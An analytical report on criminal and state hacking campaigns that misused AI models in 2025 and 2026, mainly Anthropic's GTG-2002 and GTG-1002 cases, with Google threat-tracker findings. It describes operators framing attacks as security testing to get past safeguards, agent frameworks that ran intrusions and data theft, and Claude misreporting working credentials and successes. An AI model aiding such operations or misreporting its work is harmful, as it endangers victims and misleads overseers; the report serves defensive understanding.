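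The operator gave Claude Code a standing file of preferred methods and priorities. According to Anthropic, Claude still chose how to enter networks, which data to copy and how to word the threats. After discovering the operation, the company banned the accounts and shared technical traces of the attacks with partners. It also began developing a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method.

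### The other cases in the August report

GTG-2002 was one of ten case studies in the August report, and the only one in which Anthropic described Claude working inside victims' networks. Most of the others resembled the chat misuse that OpenAI reported that year.

The longest of them concerned North Koreans who held remote technology jobs under false identities. OpenAI had mostly seen such people applying for work. Anthropic also saw them doing the work, and about 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. Anthropic classified 61% of their activity as building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% as general programming, 10% as interview preparation and 3% as work on servers. They also asked Claude to explain a colleague's emoticon and a remark about a picnic.

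Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude, and that AI had therefore removed a bottleneck. North Korea previously had to train such people for years. The workers' questions, which Anthropic again reproduced in simulated form, suggest large gaps in knowledge. But a developer sees only the tasks that people bring to its model, so a competent programmer who hands over all the dull work can look unskilled. Many of these workers plausibly depended on Claude, but it is difficult to establish that all of them did.

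Another case involved a ransomware seller in the United Kingdom, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-5004. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware alone cost $400, a full kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software cost $1,200. The seller claimed in advertisements that the products were for education and research.

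Anthropic thought the seller could not have built the encryption or fixed faults in the software without Claude. If so, this is a clearer example of uplift than anything in OpenAI's hacking cases, because the model gave someone an ability they lacked. Anthropic documented the advertisements and analysed the malware, but reported no buyers or victims. Claude helped write the product, and a customer would have carried out any attack later, on their own computer.

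The most serious of the remaining cases was a nine-month campaign against Vietnam by an actor who was probably Chinese. The actor used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst in 12 of the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The actor appears to have compromised targets including major telecommunications companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. Anthropic describes Claude as an assistant throughout, so the actor evidently did not need an autonomous agent to do a lot of damage.

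Anthropic also described a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. People in Russia, Britain and Ukraine submitted the samples, which suggests that someone was already using the malware. OpenAI had rarely been able to link chatbot-generated code so closely to a program in circulation.

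North Korean hackers who used fake job interviews to infect software developers' computers opened four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Automated checks banned two immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without entering a prompt. Anthropic presents this as a success, and it was one for the company's own service, but the hackers carried on elsewhere and, according to outside researchers, compromised more than 140 victims.

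The last four cases involved fraud. One criminal used Claude to build profiles of people from data that malware had stolen from their computers, and others used it to develop a shop for stolen credit cards and a service selling false identities. The fourth case was a Telegram bot for romance scammers. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, offered several companies' models, and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Anthropic learned of the bot from an independent researcher's lead.

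### The espionage campaign, GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage operation against about 30 organisations. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic labelled the group behind the operation GTG-1002. Two months after detecting the activity, Anthropic described the operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and in a shorter post of the same title.

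Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" in the full report and wrote of "a small number of cases" in the post, but gave no exact figure. Some press accounts did not distinguish attempted intrusions from successful ones. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the more sceptical articles, introduced the campaign as a breach of at least 30 organisations. Anthropic has not named the victims, but wrote that the successful intrusions reached major technology companies and government agencies.

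Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence on their own because an attacker can imitate them. Klein said he could not disclose all of the company's grounds for the attribution, so outsiders can't fully check it.

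Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with access to private models would have been safer using those than an American service likely to detect it. She suggested that the hackers may have wanted Washington to notice. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that people working for a state often use the most convenient tool, even when it could expose them. OpenAI had repeatedly caught users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, including some who gave ChatGPT their internal reports.

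### Who did what in each phase

Before attacking anyone, the group had to build a framework, software that organised the agents' work. Klein said people had built it and called this the hardest part of the system. The framework connected Claude to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models use outside tools. It divided each intrusion into tasks for several instances of Claude, collected the results, and kept a record so that work could resume days later. The tools were mostly open-source programs for scanning networks, cracking passwords and examining databases. As in the extortion campaign, the operators presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing.

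An operator began a campaign against an organisation by entering its name as a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems with very little guidance. It could survey several organisations at once while keeping the information on each separate. For one eventual victim, it mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems.

Claude next looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested that the code would work. In Anthropic's example, this took Claude between one and four hours. The operator then spent between two and ten minutes reading Claude's findings and approving the break-in.

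Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on other systems. People reviewed what it had collected and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Otherwise, Claude chose where to go next based on what it found.

Claude had the most freedom when collecting data. At one targeted technology company, the operators told it to search the databases, and it extracted information, identified what was proprietary and sorted it by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of this phase, Claude worked for two to six hours. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving the final selection of data to take. By then Claude had already created a hidden account for later access and downloaded its results, so a good deal of harm was possible before the operator's approval.

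Claude also kept notes throughout the operation on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. These notes let one operator take over from another. Anthropic saw evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions, presumably for longer-term spying.

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, a figure that outside experts soon disputed. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Logan Graham of Anthropic testified to Congress that, by his preliminary estimate, one operator with Claude had done the work of a team of ten (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

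Claude was also fast, although less so than Anthropic first claimed. Anthropic originally wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". A person typing commands could not match even the corrected rate, but it is ordinary for automated software, and network scanners have worked faster than people for decades.

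Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the intrusions failed, so it is unclear how much these errors contributed.

### Ten days of investigation

Graham, who heads the team that tests Claude for dangerous capabilities, told Congress that an automated system flagged the activity and that people began investigating immediately. This was within two weeks of the first attack Anthropic could confirm. The company then took ten days to establish the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to go through the very large volume of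 records produced by the attackers' use of Claude.

Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It shared indicators of compromise with other AI developers and companies under private agreements. Some security researchers complained that it did not publish any.

On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify about the campaign at a hearing on 17 December, and Graham appeared for the company. The committee wrote in its letter that the campaign showed what a well-resourced state group could do with commercial American AI, even when the provider had strong safeguards and responded rapidly. It took nearly all of its facts from Anthropic's report, so the letter is good evidence of how seriously legislators took the case but doesn't independently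 confirm any of it.

Like GTG-2002, the hackers were using Anthropic's product in ways its rules prohibited. Graham also clarified that they had not broken into the company or tampered with Claude.

### How the campaigns compare

| | GTG-2002 | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Apparently one criminal outside the US | A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state |
| Aim | Extortion | Espionage |
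| Tools | Claude Code, with a file of the operator's preferred methods | Several instances of Claude Code in a purpose-built framework, with mostly open-source security tools |
| Human role | Directed the operation throughout | Built the framework, chose targets and approved a few important steps |
| Result | At least 17 organisations targeted; sensitive data stolen; payments unknown | About 30 organisations targeted; a handful breached |

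Anthropic called the espionage campaign an escalation from GTG-2002 because people had intervened much less often, even though the campaign was larger. In November it wrote that the actor in GTG-2002 had started from compromised remote-access connections and that people had remained "very much in the loop". In August it had instead stressed that Claude was making both tactical and strategic decisions and that a single operator could now match a whole criminal team. The two descriptions are compatible, since a person can direct an operation while leaving many choices to the model. But each time, Anthropic described its newest case in the terms that made it most remarkable, so comparisons of the two should allow for this.

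Greater autonomy did not obviously produce better results. The extortionist may well have got into more organisations than GTG-1002 did, although Anthropic's figures are too vague to confirm this. If so, the difference probably had more to do with the choice of targets than with the software. The extortionist could attack any organisation with weak defences, while GTG-1002 wanted particular companies and agencies, some of which presumably had excellent security teams.

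### What was new

The model acted on the victims' systems, which is the important difference from chat misuse. Klein told CyberScoop that as recently as March 2025, threat actors were copying and pasting from Claude's chat window. In GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, Claude ran commands on a victim's network, received the results and used them to choose its next command. The attacker did not have to understand each step, or even be present for it.

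Both campaigns used familiar methods. Graham told Congress that GTG-1002 had used no fundamentally new attack techniques, and GTG-2002's threat to publish stolen data was an established form of extortion. In this narrow sense, OpenAI's remark about "old playbooks", published between Anthropic's two disclosures, also applied to agents. But it is less reassuring about agents, because the need for skilled labour had been one of the main limits on how often criminals and spies could use those playbooks. If agents let one person do the work of ten, the same methods can reach many more victims.

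The change also affected what a ban could achieve. When a developer bans someone for chat misuse, that person gets no further help but keeps any text or code they already have. Banning an agent's operator can stop an intrusion that is under way, but it does not close a hidden account on the victim's network or recover access that the attacker has passed to another team. Telling the victims was therefore an essential part of Anthropic's response to GTG-1002, whereas OpenAI could deal with many of its propaganda cases without contacting the targets.

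Anthropic had better evidence of the damage than developers had in most chat cases, because the agents' records contained stolen credentials, extracted data and Claude's progress reports. But Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so investigators could not rely on those reports to count intrusions. Anthropic had to validate the intrusions separately, which is a good reason to trust its count of a "handful" more than any larger number taken from the attackers' files.

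## How did agent-run misuse spread in 2026?

People had to build the software that organised GTG-1002's agents, and Jacob Klein called it the hardest part of the system. By September 2026, hackers could download comparable software for free. Anthropic wrote that month that the same way of working had spread to every class of actor it had investigated. Its hacking cases involved a Russian espionage group, criminals with suspected ties to a well-known extortion collective, Chinese-speaking operators who included two undergraduates, a thief who targeted AI companies, and a lone political hacker.

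They used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its more capable models, and said that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful hacking. It also said that it had picked its most notable and novel cases, which were not typical misuse. The cases therefore show that very different people could run agents against real victims, but they can't be used to estimate how many people did.

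| Actor | Aim | Scale | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006: Russian-speaking, consistent with the state group Midnight Blizzard | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine and drone makers | More than 20 organisations targeted | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone software and over 300,000 identity records stolen |
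| GTG-50014: several clusters of criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective | Data theft and extortion | Many companies, plus thousands of their client organisations | Set general goals and handled extortion and sales | More than a terabyte taken from one victim; ransom payments unknown |
| GTG-10007: Chinese-speaking, probably in Changsha | Espionage and finding new software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted | Built the agents' workflows and took part in some intrusions | Student and citizen records stolen; over a dozen possible new flaws found in one month |
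| GTG-50020: Russian-speaking and financially motivated | Extortion, then access to AI models | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days | Set the scope for each target, while some attacks ran unsupervised | One AI vendor's API keys stolen; never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
| GTG-50029: one French-speaking hacktivist | Exposing people connected to a political movement | 42 organisations targeted | Built tools and managed the agents | Internal access to at least 14 organisations; a searchable site of personal data published |

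As in 2025, several of these figures are for targets rather than break-ins. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the Russian campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations the group had only studied or put in its plans.

### A hacktivist and an espionage group

In the spring of 2026, GTG-50029, a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that served them. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys.

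The hacktivist used a framework that managed several agents at once. The agents surveyed targets from outside and inside, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. According to Anthropic, Claude also helped the hacktivist write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites.

The agents took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist also stole party membership and donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications that included data on minors. At one media outlet, a hidden script collected identifying details from thousands of readers' browsers while the hacktivist looked for the accounts of editorial staff. The hacktivist tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring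 the website from them would have reinfected it.

The most lasting harm probably came from a search engine the hacktivist built, which combined the stolen records with material from older leaks, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. It held tens of millions of rows. The hacktivist published it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. Building such a platform is mostly ordinary software engineering, such as matching phone numbers between databases and ranking search results. Coding agents are very good at this work, and a classifier that looks for hacking might not flag it.

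GTG-20006 went after much better-defended targets. It mainly spied on members of the Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic service, and on companies that make military drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the system's design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product.

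The group reached some people by compromising at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. This let it redirect guests to malware and combine hotel records with data from the guests' devices to pick out people connected with Ukraine. In a separate intrusion, it took over the central account server of a North African government technology authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

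Agents did much of the routine work in the phishing campaigns. They registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. People mostly intervened to improve the agents' instructions.

The agents' work on malware may matter more to defenders. Security companies normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to spend time and money on new ones. GTG-20006 had agents monitor whether security products recognised its malware and, if one did, rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted this burden back onto defenders. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not say how long a rebuild took or how often the new version got past a real victim's defences. It also qualified its broader claim, that capable attackers can now outpace new detections, with "at least in theory".

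### Does skill still separate spies from criminals?

Anthropic concluded from these cases that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Investigators used to treat a complex, well-run intrusion as a sign that a state was behind it, because few others could afford the people to carry it out. Anthropic now thinks that states and criminals have access to the same capabilities and differ mainly in what they want.

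The cases support this view most strongly by showing how much work a few people can do. After breaching a software company, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this. In another intrusion, an operator went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it work out the details.

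GTG-50020 used agents in a similar way. It tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the API keys it held, then tried the same attack, with small changes for each target, on about 30 AI companies in four days. Attacking that many companies would once have required a team, or at least much more time.

But most of these people were not beginners. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and GTG-50020 had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data in one of those intrusions and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. One of the operators in GTG-10007 had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The hacktivist comes closest to the amateur in Anthropic's argument, but Anthropic reveals almost nothing about that person's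 training. Most of the cases show people with some experience doing far more than they could have done without AI, which is weaker evidence that AI can make a novice the equal of a state hacker.

The actors also seemed to differ in skill. The French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate ran an impressive operation that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in their code. But the affiliate also exposed the address of one of their own servers, along with several access tokens, and ran a shop for stolen payment cards on a web address that imitated the French national police. GTG-20006 compromised hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach particular guests, and took over WhatsApp accounts in a way that kept the owners from noticing that someone else was reading their messages. A criminal with the same model could perhaps have done this too, but none of the criminals in the report seems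 to have been as patient.

Anthropic itself still used sophistication as a clue to who was behind an operation. It linked one of GTG-20006's operators to Russian state espionage mainly because of the operator's choice of targets and "tradecraft", meaning the methods and habits of an experienced spy.

The old signals work least well for GTG-10007, which Anthropic calls an espionage operation. Some of its work looks like a state's. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule to collect public material from sources including US military and government websites, and another workflow surveyed foreign government networks. However, two of its operators were undergraduates, and the group also targeted more than a dozen Chinese companies. Anthropic wrote that the operators' hands-on work was exclusively against victims in China, which seems to conflict with its statement that the group retrieved citizen records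 from a Southeast Asian government agency. The agents may have done that part without much human involvement. Anthropic does not name a sponsor, and the evidence could fit students working for a state, for a contractor or for themselves.

GTG-10007 also provides the best evidence that AI can replace scarce expertise. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Finding one in a security product normally takes a specialist a long time. The group had agents study these products around the clock, suggest possible flaws, and test attacks on copies in a laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may not be real, although the group did confirm several flaws in one major security product in its own laboratory. CyberScoop credited the work to two undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators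 were undergraduates, so more experienced colleagues may have designed the system.

Anthropic wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, even though two of the actors attacked or discovered previously unknown flaws. Both can be true if the flaws were new but the kinds of attack were familiar. Still, a familiar method is little help to victims, because defenders can't install a fix that doesn't exist.

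Anthropic is right that a large or fast operation no longer implies a large organisation, but its cases don't fully support its claim about skill. It would need to show that people with little experience got results like GTG-20006's against similarly protected targets, but the hacktivist's victims were mostly political parties, media outlets and think tanks, which probably had weaker defences than a defence ministry.

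### The 832 banned accounts

Three months before the September report, Anthropic published a broader study of ordinary offenders as well as remarkable ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards flagged some of the accounts, and Anthropic's investigators found others.

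The researchers chose these accounts from a larger set that Anthropic had banned, keeping those with enough detail to identify the techniques involved. The sample was therefore not random and probably favoured people who used Claude heavily or explained what they were doing. It also left out anyone the company had failed to catch.

The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Anthropic had also used in its Vietnam case. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, with a typical account using 16.

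Most of these people wanted help making tools. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware. About 65% had used it to disguise files or code, and about 55% to weaken a victim's defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it to move laterally between machines inside a victim's network. By this measure, the kind of work Claude did for GTG-1002 was still rare among banned hackers in March 2026.

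The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Anthropic wanted someone who had built working malware to receive a substantial score even if the company knew of no victims. The researchers acknowledge that the score measures how worrying a case is but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

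The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers note that some of this increase may have come from better detection. If investigators became better at finding serious offenders, the average case would look worse even if hackers behaved as before. But the mix of techniques also changed as one would expect if more people were using Claude inside victims' networks. Searching for accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The researchers describe these shifts as subtle.

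Lateral movement was the best single sign of a high-risk actor. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. However, the researchers gave lateral movement one of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so the association may partly reflect how they designed the score.

An actor's technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation there. This is better evidence for Anthropic's argument about sophistication than the September case studies, because it covers hundreds of actors. But Anthropic had to judge skill largely from how people used Claude, and errors in those judgments would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a lot. The result also does not show that unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones,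 because the score does not measure success.

The choice of product made no clear difference either. About 80% of the actors had used Claude Code, and their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used the ordinary chat window or connected their own software to the model. Many people evidently used a coding agent much as they would have used a chatbot, to write a program to run later.

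The researchers concluded that orchestration, meaning how an actor gets a model to link many steps of an attack, distinguishes the most dangerous actors. Their main example is GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 differed because it had Claude carry out the techniques in sequence and decide what to do next.

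This explanation is persuasive for GTG-1002, but the researchers could not test it on the other 831 accounts. ATT&CK has no category for an agent choosing its own next step, so orchestration does not appear in the 13,873 observations. The researchers want MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, to add such categories, and Anthropic has begun discussing this with MITRE. Anthropic is also developing detection signals for long sequences of autonomous actions and has expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques most closely associated with high scores.

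### Google's reports from November 2025 to September 2026

Google provides a partial check on Anthropic's account, because its Mandiant staff investigate break-ins at the victims' end, whichever model the attacker used.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, reported mainly on malware that contacted a model while running on a victim's computer and used the code or commands it received in return. Ordinary malware contains all its own instructions. Anthropic was about to disclose a different use of AI.

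In the report, Google listed five examples of what it called malware with novel AI capabilities and marked three as having appeared in real operations. The first, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to confuse AI-based security tools but did not call a model. The second, QUIETVAULT, stole software developers' credentials and used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more. The third, PROMPTSTEAL, came from APT28, a Russian government-backed group that used it against Ukraine. It queried an openly available Chinese model for commands to gather documents and information about the computer. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a model in a live operation.

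The other two were experiments. PROMPTFLUX was supposed to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection, but its developers had disabled the function that would have installed the new version, and it could not yet compromise a victim's device. PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept for ransomware. Google described all this as a new phase of AI abuse, which was accurate in that such malware had started to appear. But PROMPTSTEAL's developers could presumably have written its short commands themselves, so it is unclear how much they gained by using a model.

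Google was more restrained three months later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, covered the last quarter of 2025 and reported no breakthrough capabilities among state hackers or propagandists. It described another experimental program, HONESTCUE, which prompted Gemini to write the code it used to download further malware. The prompts would have looked harmless to anyone who did not know their source. Google thought one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

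Google also found that state hackers and criminals were becoming interested in agents. APT31, a Chinese group, tried agent tools while asking Gemini to analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets. Sellers in the criminal market advertised Xanthorox as a custom, privately hosted AI for hacking, but it ran on commercial models, including Gemini. Criminals apparently found it hard to build good models of their own, which gives the developers of commercial models some power to stop them.

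In its review of 2025, Mandiant said it did not consider that the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. It attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. This is consistent with GTG-1002, because a handful of AI-run breaches would be a very small share of a year's intrusions.

By May 2026 Google was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". The 11 May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use the exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, on a large scale against a popular tool for managing computer systems. It would have let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass the second login check. Google told the vendor about the flaw and thought it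 may have prevented the attack.

Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The code contained long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook style and an invented severity rating, all typical of AI-written programs. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argued that the flaw lay in the logic of the targeted software, where a developer had assumed that something could be trusted, and that models are better than traditional scanning tools at noticing such mistakes. That makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't prove it. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no conversation records that could show how the flaw was found.

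According to the same report, APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of similar requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. This resembles GTG-10007's research, except that APT45 started from published flaws. A suspected Chinese actor also used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. One framework recorded what it learned about the target and chose which scanning tool to use next, and the other looked for weaknesses and tested whether they were real. Google describes this reconnaissance but does not report a successful break-in.

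Malware that calls a model had also become more capable. PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET first identified, gives an attacker hidden access to Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and a goal, and Gemini returns taps and swipes for the malware to perform. Earlier examples had mostly used a model to generate a piece of code, whereas PROMPTSPY repeatedly used one to choose its next action. Google disabled the associated accounts and other assets and found no apps containing the malware in its official store.

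The next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. Its most striking case came from a Mandiant investigation in the second quarter. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money had compromised an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and carry out a campaign to steal credentials from other organisations. The agents searched for vulnerable systems, fixed problems as they arose and collected thousands of credentials.

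ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* first says that agents also carried out the original break-in, but its fuller description, like Help Net Security's, says the attacker broke in and then deployed the agents. The attacker also had instruction files ready as playbooks, so the six hours exclude at least some of the human preparation. Even so, the campaign was over before many organisations would have finished investigating their first alert. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that criminals would gravitate to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

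This case matters because the evidence came from an investigation of a victim's systems rather than from a developer's account records. Mandiant reached a similar conclusion about speed from different evidence. But Google owns Mandiant and, like Anthropic, sells AI, so it has some interest in presenting AI as powerful.

Google also found a server on which someone was organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services, Help Net Security reported. The average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lost control of one API key for about three weeks and estimated that the attacker's usage would have cost about $600,000.

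Chinese espionage groups were experimenting too. One used Gemini to design a framework to observe a target, choose an action and carry it out. Google saw only attempts to build it, and disabled the group's assets. Another group could switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write exploits and phishing messages. By 16 November, Google's assessment was firmer, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) carried the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

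A third espionage group may have used AI without an account that a developer could ban. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reported that Google suspected UNC6508, a group with links to China, of installing a downloadable AI model inside cloud systems it had breached. The group had previously targeted medical, academic and military research organisations in North America.

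## How much of the work did the AI do on its own?

The most quoted figure in these reports is probably Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic did not publish the counts behind it.

Anthropic wrote that the estimate came from "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". It also noticed a large gap between the amount of data going into Claude and the amount of text coming out, and inferred that Claude was analysing the stolen files itself rather than explaining them to a person. But Anthropic did not say how many actions it had counted, how many of them a person had asked for, or what it treated as one unit of tactical work. It also described the split in two ways, with Claude executing 80 to 90% of "tactical operations" in one passage and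 people contributing 10 to 20% of "total effort" in another. Total effort would normally include building the framework that organised the agents, which tactical operations would probably leave out.

Anthropic also cited Claude's speed, as Fortune (2025) reported, but speed is weak evidence of who made the decisions. The company doesn't say whether it credited Claude with work done by the framework and the existing scanning programs.

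The estimate also doesn't seem to be a share of time. In two examples described earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude worked for hours and the operator for minutes, which puts Claude's share of the time between about 86 and 99%. Time would be a poor measure because a faster model would have a smaller share for doing the same work.

### An invented example

The intrusion in this table is invented, including all the times. It shows how far the answer depends on what an investigator counts.

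| Step | Who did it | Minutes | Major decision? | Could older software do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the organisation | Person | 5 | Yes | No |
| 2. Scan its systems | AI | 40 | No | Yes |
| 3. List the programs running on them | AI | 10 | No | Yes |
| 4. Check for known weaknesses | AI | 60 | No | Yes |
| 5. Write code to use one of them | AI | 60 | No | No |
| 6. Approve the break-in | Person | 5 | Yes | No |
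| 7. Collect passwords | AI | 20 | No | Yes |
| 8. Try them on other machines | AI | 30 | No | Yes |
| 9. Decide which data to copy | AI | 60 | Yes | No |
| 10. Write up the results | AI | 20 | No | No |

The AI did eight of the ten steps and 97% of the work by time, but made only one of the three major decisions. Older software could already have done five of those eight steps, so a sceptic could reasonably credit the AI with three new steps out of ten.

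Even the 80% depends on how the investigator counts steps. If the organisation has ten machines and the investigator counts the scan of each one as a separate step, the AI's share rises to 17 of 19 steps, or 89%, although the attack is the same.

Counting preparation time makes a bigger difference. If the person spent three 40-hour weeks building the framework, the AI's share of total time in this one attack drops to 4%. If the person then uses the framework against 30 similar organisations, the AI's share rises to about 55%. A share of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty, since one badly chosen target can make the other nine steps worthless.

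Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with several quite different campaigns. Its account of which decisions people kept for themselves is more informative.

### The objections of November 2025

The day after Anthropic published its report, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", according to CyberScoop. Anthropic had largely conceded this by describing the tools as mostly open-source. Beaumont's point is useful to defenders, because a company that can detect a network scanner can detect it whether a person or a model started it. But it does not establish how much of the work the model did, which is the subject of the 80 to 90% claim.

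heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack quoted him complaining that most organisations could not even get people to choose decent passwords, and that attackers were still wrecking them with simple scripts. His complaint is a sensible argument about priorities, and Mandiant's review of 2025 supports it, but it does not address whether Anthropic's account of this campaign is accurate.

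Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic's report recommends better safeguards, more sharing of threat information and more use of AI in defence, but not such regulation. Anthropic sells AI for defence, so it had something to gain, though disclosing that spies had used its product against about 30 organisations could also have put customers off. Meta had an interest too, since it published open models.

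The Stack found a better reason for caution in Anthropic's record. In a 2024 post, the company's security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan examined Clinton's example and found that the model appeared to have made up both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

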